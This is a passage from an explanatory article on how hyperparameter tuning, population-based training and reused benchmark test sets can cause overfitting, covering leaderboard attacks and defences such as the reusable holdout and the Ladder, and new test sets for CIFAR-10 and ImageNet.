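In most runs without a gap, both rules picked the same configuration. Choosing on the test set gains nothing when one configuration is clearly best. For 35 of the 40 combinations of design and benchmark, the average gap was smaller than the standard deviation between repeated runs. As a check, Fregonara and colleagues trained models on the test examples, which brought accuracy to nearly 100 per cent. Choosing hyperparameters on the test set achieved at most 9.6 per cent of that gain.

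They report a statistically significant gap for all 40 combinations, but we learn little from this because the gap can never be negative. The second winner has the highest test score of the 30 by definition, so their test needed only enough runs with a positive gap. The size of the gap is more informative. Comparing it with the standard deviation somewhat understates its importance, because random variation averages out over many runs, while the advantage from test-set tuning is always in the same direction.

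### The case for reporting it openly

Fregonara and colleagues want to "normalize" test-set tuning and encourage researchers to report it openly. They argue that it inflates scores only a little and hardly changes rankings when everyone does it. Researchers who think an admission would look like fraud are also more likely to hide their tuning, and readers then can't tell which scores are comparable.

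Their own figures show that disclosure matters, because tuning on the test set can change which model ranks first. On MRPC, the DeBERTa model leads the RoBERTa model by 86.23 per cent to 85.96 when both are tuned on validation data. If only RoBERTa's developers tuned on the test set, it would score 87.13 and appear to lead by 0.9 points. The second-placed model would also overtake the first on MNIST-1D and RTE if only its developers did this.

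Tuning every method on the test set may still change their rankings if some methods have more hyperparameters than others. Cawley and Talbot warn that biased evaluation favours methods more prone to overfitting the selection score. Fregonara and colleagues gave all the designs on each benchmark the same four or five hyperparameters and the same budget, so their experiment could hardly reveal this problem.

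Each search also tried only 30 configurations. For random search this may not matter much. If all configurations were equally good and had independent errors, trying 300 instead of 30 would raise the expected inflation only from 2.04 to about 2.9 standard errors. Fregonara and colleagues repeated the experiment for one MNIST-1D network with 100 configurations, and the two rules still agreed in about half of the runs. But they also used larger validation and test sets, which makes agreement more likely, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of trying more configurations.

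They acknowledge that random search is a weak way to exploit a test set. Bayesian optimisation, or a person who adjusts settings after each result, could produce larger gaps. Their experiment also covers a single search, not years of searches by many groups on the same test set.

The case for reporting test-set tuning honestly is therefore stronger than the case for treating it as normal. The tuning also brought little real benefit. When Fregonara and colleagues scored the chosen CIFAR-10 configurations on 2,000 separate images, those selected on the test set did about as well as those selected on a validation set. A team that has enough data for a validation set but tunes on the test set instead mainly gains a higher published score.

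### Repeated and nested cross-validation

Repeated cross-validation makes the selection score less noisy. In five-fold cross-validation, a program divides the data into five parts, trains on four, scores on the fifth, and repeats this until it has scored on each part once. Doing this with five different divisions gives 25 scores to average for each configuration. Results from a single division can easily be misleading. Cawley and Talbot compared two classifiers on 100 random divisions of one data set, and the one that was slightly better on average did worse on 36 of them.

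Most of the reduction in test regret comes from the first round of five-fold cross-validation. For elastic net on 500 examples, scored by accuracy, Schneider and colleagues' statistical model implies a test regret of about 1.1 points with one split, 0.5 with one round of five-fold cross-validation and 0.35 with five rounds. A search over 30 configurations needs 30 training runs with one split, 150 with one round and 750 with five.

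Reshuffling draws a new random split of the data for each configuration instead of reusing one. This takes no extra computation and prevents any single split from influencing the whole search. But configurations are then scored on different data, so the luck of the split no longer cancels out when they are compared. Across all conditions, Schneider and colleagues found that reshuffling made overtuning slightly more common and slightly larger. It helped when each configuration was scored by ROC AUC on a single split. There it lowered test regret by about 0.6 points but raised score inflation by about 5.5 points, so a team that judged it by inflation would have rejected it.

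Nested cross-validation doesn't improve the choice. It estimates how well the whole procedure works, including the search:

1. Divide the data into five outer parts and set one aside.
2. Run the entire search on the other four, with its own cross-validation inside them, and train a model with the winning configuration.
3. Score that model on the part set aside.
4. Repeat for each outer part and average the five scores.

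Each search runs without the examples used to measure its result, so the average includes any harm from overfitting the selection score. *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation*, a textbook section on choosing input features, explains that cross-validation can't measure the effect of a selection step done outside it. The five searches may choose different configurations, so the average measures the search procedure, not any one model. To get a model to use, the team runs the search once more on all the data. With 30 configurations and five inner folds, the five outer searches take 750 training runs and the final search another 150, not counting the models trained with the winning configurations.

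Holding out a separate set just for choosing among the leading configurations takes less compute, but it can make the final models worse because it leaves less data for the search. Schneider and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Lévesque, who found this when tuning classifiers on 118 data sets.

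## Population-based training

Random search and Bayesian optimisation usually train each configuration from scratch and keep its hyperparameters fixed throughout. Population-based training (PBT) changes hyperparameters while the networks train. It also overwrites low-scoring networks with copies of high-scoring ones, so validation scores affect which weights continue training as well as which model the team keeps at the end.

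### The algorithm and its first results

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced the method at DeepMind. A typical version works like this:

1. Start a population of networks, often called workers, with random weights and random hyperparameters, and train them in parallel by gradient descent.
2. At regular intervals, score every worker on a validation set. If the workers play games, average the rewards from their recent games instead.
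3. If a worker is in the bottom 20 per cent, replace its weights and hyperparameters with those of a random worker from the top 20 per cent.
4. Multiply each copied hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2, at random.
5. Continue training from the copied weights and return to step 2. At the end, keep the worker with the highest score.

With enough hardware, population-based training (PBT) takes about as long as training one network. It also finds a schedule of hyperparameter values for different stages of training. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026) describes PBT mathematically as continuous training interrupted by jumps, in which workers restart from the fittest members of the population.

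Jaderberg and colleagues compared PBT with random search on games, and with carefully tuned schedules on translation and image generation. PBT and the baseline had the same number of workers in the game and image experiments.

| Task | Workers | Measure | Without PBT | With PBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 DeepMind Lab levels | 40 | Per cent of human score | 93 | 106 |
| Four Atari games | 80 | Per cent of human score | 147 | 181 |
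| Six StarCraft II mini-games | 30 | Per cent of human score | 36 | 39 |
| English–German translation | 32 | BLEU on test text | 22.30 | 22.65 |
| Generating small images | 45 | Inception score | 6.45 | 6.89 |

BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, and the Inception score uses a classifier to judge generated images. The systems are long out of date, but PBT is still used, particularly in reinforcement learning.

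### A high score now and a low score later

PBT relies on two proxies. The validation score or game reward stands in for true performance, and the current score stands in for the score at the end of training. More validation data makes the first proxy more accurate but not the second.

At a high learning rate, a network takes large steps and keeps overshooting good settings of its weights. Cutting the rate lets the network settle and raises its score at once, but the network then moves too slowly to find much better settings. People who tune learning-rate schedules by hand therefore often keep the rate high for much of training.

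Suppose two workers train for five rounds. Worker A cuts its learning rate to a tenth just before the last round, while worker B makes the same cut after the first. If they never copied each other, their true accuracies would be:

| Round | Worker A | Worker B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 63 | 69 |
| 3 | 65 | 71 |
| 4 | 67 | 72 |
| 5 | 76 | 72 |

Under PBT, A copies B after round 2 because A is six points behind, and the population finishes at about 72 instead of 76. The scores in this example contain no errors, so a larger validation set would not have helped. The cut in learning rate would also be hard to reverse, because restoring the old rate takes 13 successive increases of 20 per cent, and each one is likely to lower the worker's score at first and so get the worker replaced.

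In *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021) let PBT control the learning rate of 50 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, and it cut the rate early in training. The classifier with the best validation score averaged 70.9 per cent test accuracy. Random search reached 76.0 per cent, but it used a hand-tuned schedule and only had to find the right scale for it.

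### Faster Improvement Rate PBT

Dalibard and Jaderberg's remedy, FIRE PBT, divides the workers into several sub-populations and a group of evaluators. One sub-population runs ordinary PBT. The others favour weights that improve quickly once training switches to the hyperparameters of the next sub-population in line. To find such weights, an evaluator repeats these steps:

1. Copy the weights of a worker from one of these patient sub-populations.
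2. Copy the hyperparameters of the best worker in the next sub-population.
3. Train with this combination and record how quickly the score improves. Faster improvement than other evaluators achieve from a similar score makes the original worker fitter.
4. If the evaluator is clearly improving faster than the worker whose hyperparameters it borrowed, that worker copies the evaluator's weights.

In the invented example, an evaluator could take A's weights after round 3 and train them at B's low learning rate. A's weights would probably soon outperform B's, so A would survive despite its lower score.

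With 50 workers, FIRE PBT reached an average test accuracy of 76.1 per cent on ImageNet, about the same as the hand-tuned schedule. On two simulated walking tasks, it learned faster than PBT and random search and finished with a higher score. But it assumes that when two networks have similar scores and hyperparameters, the one improving faster will finish higher. It also needs a fairly large population. *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2025) compared five earlier versions of PBT with eight workers each, and FIRE PBT came last, probably because its sub-populations were too small.

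### Multiple-Frequencies PBT

Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, tried to measure long-term performance more directly by letting some workers train longer between selections. Their method, MF-PBT, divides 32 workers into four sub-populations of eight, which select every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million training steps respectively. Within each sub-population, altered copies of the top quarter replace the bottom quarter. Better workers from other sub-populations can replace those in the third quarter. The program always copies the better worker's weights, and it also copies the hyperparameters if that worker comes from a sub-population that selects less often. It doesn't copy hyperparameters from sub-populations that select more often, because those hyperparameters may have done well only in the short term.

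The tests used simulated robots that learn to move. The table gives typical rewards over seven repetitions, with PBT selecting every million steps.

| Task | Random search, 50 million steps | PBT, 50 million | Random search, 1 billion | PBT, 1 billion | MF-PBT, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
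| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

PBT beat random search on three of the five tasks after 50 million steps, but was behind on four after a billion. On Walker2D it hardly improved after the early stage, while random search more than doubled its reward. A version of PBT that chose new hyperparameters by Bayesian optimisation also eventually fell behind random search, so the crude random changes in step 4 of the algorithm were probably not the main problem.

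No single interval between selections is best for every task. In Chebykin and colleagues' experiments, PBT variants did best on Humanoid with intervals of 10 or 33 per cent of the training budget, but on Hopper the best intervals were 1 and 3.3 per cent. Their method starts with an interval of 1 per cent and doubles it whenever progress stalls and the program restarts. Across eight tasks, it beat most earlier versions of PBT, even after four attempts to find a good interval for each of them. The exception was BG-PBT, an earlier method with restarts, which did about equally well once tuned.

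### How one lineage takes over

A worker can rank highest because of a lucky evaluation or lucky training. If the evaluation was lucky, PBT copies weights that are no better than the ones they replace. Lucky training can produce a better model, for example when an agent happens to discover a useful move, and copying then gives the rest of the population the same advantage. Jaderberg and colleagues think this is one reason PBT works so well on games.

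In their image-generation and Atari experiments, all the final workers descended from a single initial one. This seems to suggest that one worker had a decisive advantage, but repeated copying can produce much the same result by chance. Suppose all workers are equally good and their scores are pure noise, drawn afresh each round. In each round, the bottom k of N workers copy random members of the top k. The chance that two workers picked at random after the round came from the same worker before it is

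c = (3k − 1) / (N(N − 1))

and the chance that they share an ancestor after t rounds is 1 − (1 − c)ᵗ. The image-generation experiment had 45 workers and about 200 rounds, so k was 9 and the chance comes to 93 per cent. A common ancestor is therefore weak evidence that its weights or hyperparameters were especially good.

Smaller populations lose their variety faster. By the same formula, the probability that two workers share an ancestor after 50 rounds is 94 per cent in a population of ten and 31 per cent in a population of 80. On Atari, Jaderberg and colleagues found that PBT beat random search on only two of four games with ten workers, but on all four with 80. But Doulazmi and colleagues' PBT did worse on Humanoid with 64 workers than with 32, perhaps because a larger population sooner finds a way of moving that scores well at first but has limited potential, and then copies it to every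 worker.

They also tested copying on its own by giving all workers the same fixed hyperparameters and having PBT copy only weights. This beat independent training on HalfCheetah and Walker2D, but PBT could still fall behind workers that never copied each other. Since the hyperparameters never changed, the likely cause is that copying removed workers that would have done better later.

Noisy evaluations can hardly explain that result, because each score averaged 512 episodes, which made its standard error about 4 per cent of the standard deviation of single-episode scores. Jaderberg and colleagues averaged ten episodes, for a standard error of about 32 per cent, so lucky evaluations could have affected their game experiments much more. The harm from copying has therefore been measured on at least some tasks, but the harm from noisy scores is mostly inferred, because neither group varied the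 noise while keeping everything else the same.

Training luck is easier to detect, because a winning schedule can be used to train new networks from scratch. When Chebykin and colleagues did this on three image data sets, the new networks were as accurate as the originals. On Humanoid, the typical score fell by about a quarter, from 9,272 to 6,939. Scores for the best schedules from ASHA, a search method that stops weak runs early but never copies weights between runs, also fell by about a quarter, from 8,241 to 6,197. The loss therefore probably comes from picking the best of several unpredictable runs, whether or not the method copies weights between them.

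### Stricter copying for language models

Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, applied PBT to language models trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked automatically. They expected noisy scores because their validation sets were small. The one for Enigmata, a collection of logic puzzles, had 229 questions, so the score of a model that answers three-quarters of them correctly has a standard error of about 2.9 points.

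Their program therefore copies weights less readily than ordinary PBT. It considers changes only to workers in the bottom quarter. If one of these is moderately far behind the leader, the program changes that worker's hyperparameters but keeps its weights. It copies another worker's weights only if the gap exceeds a larger threshold. It also compares workers after equal amounts of running time, so that a worker can't rank higher just because it has trained for longer.

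The table shows test accuracy on Enigmata for eight workers, averaged over the last fifth of training. "Validation leader" means the worker with the highest average validation score over that period.

| Starting hyperparameters | Method | Average of all workers | Validation leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well tuned | Independent training | 75.40 | 78.00 |
| Well tuned | Copying only | 77.73 | 77.76 |
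| Well tuned | Full method | 77.59 | 78.12 |
| Poor | Independent training | 40.87 | 45.86 |
| Poor | Copying only | 70.07 | 70.47 |
| Poor | Full method | 76.40 | 76.74 |

With poor starting hyperparameters, independent runs improved at first and then deteriorated, and copying alone prevented most of the decline. With good starting hyperparameters, the full method raised the average by 2.2 points but the best model's score by only 0.12. Each condition had only one population, and eight workers that copy each other are not independent repetitions, so the 0.12-point difference is weak evidence of an improvement.

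### Whether the variants also reduce overfitting

FIRE PBT and MF-PBT were designed to correct PBT's short horizon, but both still select on the same kind of score. If a quirk of the validation set favours some weights, training them for longer doesn't remove the quirk. FIRE PBT requires an evaluator to beat its target at most points along their training curves before the target copies it, which should prevent some lucky wins. But every point is scored on the same validation images, so the check offers little protection against a quirk of those images.

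Dalibard and Jaderberg chose ImageNet classifiers using 10,000 images from the training set and tested them on a separate set of 50,000, so their results allow a rough check. The figures are averages over five experiments.

| Method | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search, hand-tuned schedule | 80.49 | 76.04 | 4.45 |
| PBT | 75.78 | 70.91 | 4.87 |
| FIRE PBT, 22 workers | 80.07 | 76.17 | 3.90 |
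| FIRE PBT, 36 workers | 80.36 | 76.43 | 3.93 |
| FIRE PBT, 50 workers | 80.59 | 76.06 | 4.53 |

Most of the gap probably comes from differences between the two sets of images. With 10,000 validation images, the standard error is about 0.4 points, so picking the best of 1,000 equally good, independent candidates would inflate validation accuracy by only 1.3 points on average. PBT's gap is 0.4 points larger than random search's, and FIRE PBT's is between 0.3 and 1.0 points smaller than PBT's. Test accuracy varied by a similar amount between repeated experiments, so these differences are weak evidence that FIRE PBT reduces overfitting. Its test accuracy gain of more than five points must come mainly from better learning-rate schedules.

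MF-PBT's results can't settle the question because the reported reward is the highest of the 32 workers' scores, and the program selects on those same scores. Random search is scored the same way, so the comparison is reasonably fair, but the winning score will still be slightly inflated.

There is better evidence that much of PBT's improvement carries over to new data. Xu and colleagues used their test questions only to report results, and their method had higher average scores than independent training on both validation and test data in all four benchmarks. In Jaderberg and colleagues' translation experiment, PBT gained 0.52 BLEU on the validation text and 0.35 on the test text. Overfitting may explain some of that difference, but the texts also differ.

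To avoid selecting on the score they planned to report, Jaderberg and colleagues chose image-generation networks using a small classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and reported the Inception score from a different classifier, trained on ImageNet. PBT improved the selection score by 0.42 and the reported score by 0.44. The apparent gain would have been 0.54 if they had reported the highest ImageNet-based score that any worker reached at any point in training.

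## How far a reused test set can mislead in theory

When research groups publish benchmark scores and build on the leading methods, the whole field is running one long search that uses the same test items in every round. Later models depend on earlier scores, so adaptive overfitting is possible. Adaptive data analysis, a branch of statistics that began with *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), studies how far measured results can then differ from the true values. In the worst case, the error is much larger than it could be if researchers had fixed all their models in advance.

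### Models fixed in advance

Suppose a test set contains n items from the population of interest, and a researcher submits one model without having learned anything about those items. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that the model's test accuracy is off by more than ε to

2e^(−2ε²n)

For k models, the chance that at least one is off by more than ε is at most k times this. If the researcher accepts a 5 per cent chance of failure, solving for ε gives a limit on the largest error:

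ε = √(ln(40k) / 2n)

With 10,000 test items, the bound on the largest error is 1.4 percentage points for one model, 2.3 for 1,000 and 3.0 for a million. The bound grows like √((log k)/n) for k models and n test items, so researchers can evaluate a very large number of models on one test set as long as nobody uses the scores to design any of them.

### Models chosen after seeing scores

The inequality assumes that the model was chosen independently of the items in the test set. A model designed in response to earlier scores may break this assumption. Suppose a researcher submits two lists of answers to a two-class test, and the lists differ on only one item. The list with the higher score has the right answer to that item. Someone who started with random guesses on 10,000 items and found the answers to 1,000 of them this way would get about 55 per cent right, without learning anything that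 helps with new items.

We can still get a valid bound by counting every model the researcher might have submitted, whatever the scores had been. Hardt and Recht picture these possibilities as a tree. The score on n items can take n + 1 values, and each value might lead the researcher to a different second model. Each of those models branches again, so k rounds allow up to about (n + 1)ᵏ models. Hoeffding's inequality applies to all of them because the tree depends only on how the researcher would respond to each possible score, not on the test items.

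But the bound depends on the logarithm of the number of models, and the logarithm of (n + 1)ᵏ is proportional to k. The bound therefore grows like √(k/n), apart from a factor that rises very slowly with n. With 1,000 submissions and 10,000 items, the bound is nearly 70 points, which is too loose to be useful.

### The boosting attack

Such a bound could simply be too pessimistic. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed that the error really can grow like √(k/n). Their boosting attack works on any two-class test whose organiser reports scores, and the attacker needs neither a model nor a look at the test items. A slightly stronger version of it goes like this:

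1. Write down 1,000 random labellings of the test set, each a list of coin-toss answers to all 10,000 items.
2. Submit each labelling and note its score.
3. If a labelling scores below half, flip all its answers, so that it scores above half.
4. For each item, take the majority answer of the 1,000 labellings, and submit the result.

The score of a random labelling varies around 50 per cent with a standard deviation of half a point. After flipping those that score below half, the average labelling is right on about 50.4 per cent of the test items. A majority vote over 1,000 labellings amplifies this small advantage. On average, 504 of the 1,000 votes on an item are right, with a standard deviation of about 16, so the majority is right on about 60 per cent of the items. On new items, the vote's accuracy is still 50 per cent. Blum and Hardt's version discards the labellings below half instead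 of flipping them, and would score about 57 per cent on the test set.

An attacker who just kept the best single labelling would gain far less. The table gives approximate scores on 10,000 items, in per cent.

| Submissions | Best single labelling | Majority vote | True accuracy of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.3 | 53.2 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 51.6 | 60.0 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 51.9 | 78.8 | 50 |

Only the final submission, the vote, uses earlier scores. The attacker can write all the random labellings in advance, so Hoeffding's inequality covers them. The bound fails only for the vote, so one round of feedback is enough to break it.

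Rounding the published scores does little to stop the attack. Blum and Hardt prove that it works even if every score is off by up to 1/√n, which is one percentage point here. Rounding to whole percentages could help the attacker slightly, because the labellings that round to 50 per cent carry the least information, and a vote that left them out would score about 61 per cent.

Blum and Hardt designed the attack to cause as much error as possible, so it shows how much error the feedback permits. It doesn't describe what researchers do, since nobody who wanted a useful classifier would submit random guesses. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) reports that a test with more classes leaves less room for this kind of overfitting, and *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) notes that heavily reused benchmarks often remain useful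 for longer than worst-case theory would suggest.

### The same error in honest work

An analyst can make much the same error without meaning to. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 numerical features. The features and labels were random, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50 per cent.

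The analyst followed a common strategy of looking for features that correlated with the label and checking them on the held-out examples. She kept a feature only if its correlation had the same sign in the training and held-out sets and was at least one standard deviation from zero in each. About one feature in 20 passes this check by luck, or roughly 500 in all. She then let 500 of these features vote on the label. The resulting classifier scored over 63 per cent on both sets.

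This is close to the boosting attack, with features in place of random labellings. The analyst was careful to confirm every feature on data she hadn't used to find it, but her mistake was to measure the finished classifier on those same held-out examples. Dwork and colleagues point out that checking the features by cross-validation would not have helped. The 13-point gap is a case of agentless Goodhart, and it is larger than the gap in the 1,000-submission attack.

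### The reusable holdout

An organiser can reduce the damage by adding random noise to every score. According to *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017), the best known bound on the error then grows like k^(1/4)/√n for k up to n. If the number of submissions rises a hundredfold, keeping the worst-case error constant takes about ten times as many test items with noise, compared with 100 times as many with exact scores. But under a standard assumption from cryptography, no method that runs in a reasonable time can stay even roughly accurate on more than about n² adaptively chosen questions.

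Dwork and colleagues got around this limit by answering most questions without revealing much about the held-out data. In their reusable holdout, the analyst can do anything with the training set but can reach the holdout set only through a program called Thresholdout:

1. The analyst submits a question, such as how accurate a certain classifier is.
2. The program works out the answer on the training set and on the holdout set.
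3. If the two answers are closer than a threshold, give or take some random noise, the program returns the training answer.
4. Otherwise it returns the holdout answer with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

With a threshold of four points, for example, an analyst whose classifier scores 83 per cent on the training set and 81 on the holdout set would usually be shown 83. She would learn only that the training score was about right. If the holdout score were 74, she would see a number near 74 and use up one unit of the budget.

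The noise comes from differential privacy, a set of techniques for publishing statistics without exposing individual records. The noise limits how much any single held-out example affects the answers, so the analyst can't fit her models to the quirks of particular examples.

If the holdout set is large enough, every answer is probably close to the truth until the analyst has overfitted the training data more times than the budget allows. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the budget grows more slowly than the square of that size. An analyst whose models rarely overfit could therefore keep asking questions almost indefinitely.

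However, the proof requires an enormous holdout set. An analyst who wants 1,000 answers all within five points of the truth, with a budget of ten and a 5 per cent chance of failure, needs about 70 million held-out examples under the constants in Dwork and colleagues' theorem. Dwork and colleagues did not mean those settings for direct use, and chose looser ones for their own experiment. In that experiment, Thresholdout stopped the analyst from overfitting a holdout set of only 10,000 examples, and she still found a good classifier when 20 of the features had a weak but real connection with the label.

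### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt had competitions in mind, such as those that the company Kaggle hosts, where teams submit lists of answers and watch a public leaderboard. A leaderboard doesn't need an accurate score for every submission. It needs one only for the best submission so far, and this weaker requirement is enough to escape the limit of about n² questions. Their method, the Ladder, handles each submission as follows:

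1. Measure its score on the hidden answers.
2. If the score beats the previous best by more than a fixed step, publish it, rounded to a multiple of the step.
3. Otherwise, show the previous best again.

Suppose the step is half a point and a team's best published score is 80.0. If its next submission scores 80.3, the team still sees 80.0. If the one after that scores 80.7, the team sees 80.5.

The guarantee comes from the same tree of possible models. With a step of one point, the published score can improve only about 100 times, no matter how many submissions the team makes. In all other rounds the team learns only that it didn't clear the bar, so most of the tree's branches disappear. With a suitable step, the error in the best score is at most of the order of

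(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

The number of submissions is back inside the logarithm, although the error now shrinks more slowly as the test set grows.

This guarantee is weak for test sets of ordinary size. With 10,000 items and 1,000 submissions, Blum and Hardt's bound is about 16 points at the best choice of step, which is more than the ten points the boosting attack gains on an ordinary leaderboard. The guarantee becomes useful with many more submissions. With a million, the bound rises only to about 19 points, while the attack would score almost 100 per cent on an ordinary leaderboard.

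The Ladder did much better in tests than its bound guarantees. Blum and Hardt ran the boosting attack on 4,000 hidden labels, using a version of the Ladder that sets its step from the standard error of the difference between submissions. The published score was no more inflated than the score of the best random labelling would be. In a series of 1,000 random labellings, a new best appears only about seven times on average, so the attacker had few labellings to combine.

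They also replayed 1,785 submissions from 200 teams in a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality. The Ladder changed a few places in the top ten, and none of the differences was statistically significant. There was little overfitting in the original contest, so the replay is evidence that the Ladder does little harm to a ranking, but not that it prevents overfitting.

Other attacks do get past the Ladder. When a submission improves enough on a participant's best score, the Ladder publishes a score close to the one it measured. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attacker who builds a model one feature at a time and keeps each feature that makes the score jump. When the answers were shuffled so that no feature could truly predict them, this attack picked ten features that all matched the leaderboard's answers by chance. *Toward a Better Understanding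 of Leaderboard* (2015) points out that a participant could also see every score by opening a new account for each submission. Blum and Hardt's stricter variant, which compares each submission with the scores of all teams, doesn't depend on participants using only one account each. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show that the protection can also weaken when a benchmark has several criteria.

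Hardt later designed the Shaky Ladder, which adds noise to both the comparison and the published score. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its worst-case error with n test items shrinks like 1/n^0.4, compared with 1/n^(1/3) for the original Ladder and 1/√n for models fixed in advance. To cut the worst-case error to a tenth, an organiser would need about 316 times as many test items with the Shaky Ladder and 1,000 times as many with the original. Hardt also proved that the original Ladder's rate is the best possible for any leaderboard that publishes scores close to the measured ones, so the improvement requires the noise.

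### Use in practice

Neither the reusable holdout nor the Ladder seems to have become common. Blum and Hardt ended their paper by suggesting a trial in a real competition, but organisers already had simpler defences. Kaggle limited how often teams could submit, and ranked the final entries on a private part of the test set whose scores it had withheld. The boosting attack gains nothing on that part, where its vote scores about 50 per cent, though the public leaderboard can still mislead teams during the contest.

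*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* also objects to the amount of test data the Ladder needs. It estimates that guaranteeing an error of one point takes a million test items, ignoring constants and logarithms. Few competitions have that many, and one that did might help its participants more by giving them the items as training data.

Both methods also need someone to keep the test answers from the researchers. Many research benchmarks have public test sets, so anyone can score a model on their own computer as often as they like, and no program can limit the feedback. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, recommends a simpler solution for a series of benchmark challenges, which is to keep several test sets and turn each one into a validation set after the round that used it. This requires new data for every round, but it works no matter how the researchers chose their models,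 provided that none of the researchers has seen scores on the new set.

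## What freshly collected test sets show

In theory, a reused test set can mislead researchers by ten points or more. Researchers have checked whether this has happened with real benchmarks by building new test sets with the original procedures and running old and new models on them. Scores usually fall, sometimes by more than ten points, but the ranking of the models hardly changes. Most of the fall seems to come from differences between the old and new data, and little from years of reuse.

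### Splitting a drop into its causes

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, divide a model's drop into three parts. Let S be the original test set and D the population behind it, and let S′ and D′ be the new set and its population. With A for accuracy, the drop is

A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)]

The first bracket contains adaptive overfitting, the second distribution shift, and the third the sampling error of the new set. Suppose a model scores 90 per cent on the original set and 80 on the new one, and its true accuracy is 88 per cent on the old population and 81 on the new. The ten-point drop is then two points of overfitting, seven of distribution shift and one of sampling error. Researchers see only the two scores, not the true accuracies. For language models, leakage also belongs in the first bracket,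 because a model that has trained on the test items does better on them than on other items from the same population.

Sampling error is the easiest cause to rule out, because with 10,000 new items the 95 per cent margin of error is at most one percentage point. To separate the other causes, researchers compare many models, since each cause should affect older and newer models differently. The invented scores below show how three models might perform on a new test set if only one cause were present.

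| Model and original score | Adaptive overfitting | Harder new items | Leakage into one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest, 80 | 79 | 69 | 80 |
| Middle, 88 | 84 | 80 | 79 |
| Newest, 94 | 86 | 89 | 94 |

If the drop in scores on a new test set comes from adaptive overfitting, the newest model loses the most, because its developers built on the most rounds of feedback from the old set. The 14-point gain from the oldest model to the newest then shrinks to seven. If the new items are harder, the weakest model loses the most, and the gain grows to 20 points. If a model trained on leaked items from the old set, its score drops on the new one, and it can fall below a model it used to beat.

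### New images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues first built a new test set for the smaller benchmark, CIFAR-10, in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018). The creators of CIFAR-10 had taken its pictures from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small images filed under about 75,000 keywords. Recht and colleagues traced each CIFAR-10 picture to its keyword, then picked unused pictures with the same keywords in the same proportions. Matching the keywords mattered because a class can contain an unexpected mix of pictures. The most common keyword in the airplane class, for example, is "stealth bomber". One researcher chose candidates by following the original instructions to annotators, and another rejected any that were unclear. They ran no classifier on the images until the set of about 2,000 was complete.

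For ImageNet, they collected photographs that people had uploaded to Flickr around the same time as the originals. They paid crowd workers to mark the ones that showed the named object, and kept 10,000. The table gives the percentage accuracy of some of the models they tested.

| Benchmark | Model | Original set | New set | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
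| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9 | 89.7 | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | cuda-convnet | 88.5 | 77.5 | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Fisher vectors | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 |

Across all the models, accuracy fell by roughly 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The ImageNet loss was equivalent to about five years of progress. Yet the models came out in nearly the same order, and their scores lay close to straight lines:

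CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

Both slopes are above 1, so each point gained on the old images came with more than a point on the new ones, on average. The best CIFAR-10 model led cuda-convnet by 9.9 points on the original images and by 18.0 on the new ones. On ImageNet, PNASNet's lead over AlexNet grew from 26.4 points to 28.2. If researchers had gained those points by fitting quirks of the old test images, the leads should have shrunk. Experiments on CIFAR-10 also take much less compute, so researchers have probably tuned far more models on it, but its later models lost less accuracy on the new images than its earlier ones did. When Recht and colleagues retuned standard hyperparameters, they recovered only about 0.6 points of the CIFAR-10 drop.

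Harder images can produce slopes above 1 by themselves. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which each image has a difficulty and each classifier a skill. The two accuracies are then related by

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = u × Φ⁻¹(original accuracy) + v

where Φ⁻¹ turns an accuracy into the matching point on a standard bell curve, and u and v depend on how the two sets differ in difficulty. With u at 1 and v at −0.5, for example, a classifier with an original accuracy of 98 per cent falls to 94.0, while one with 85 per cent falls to 70.4.

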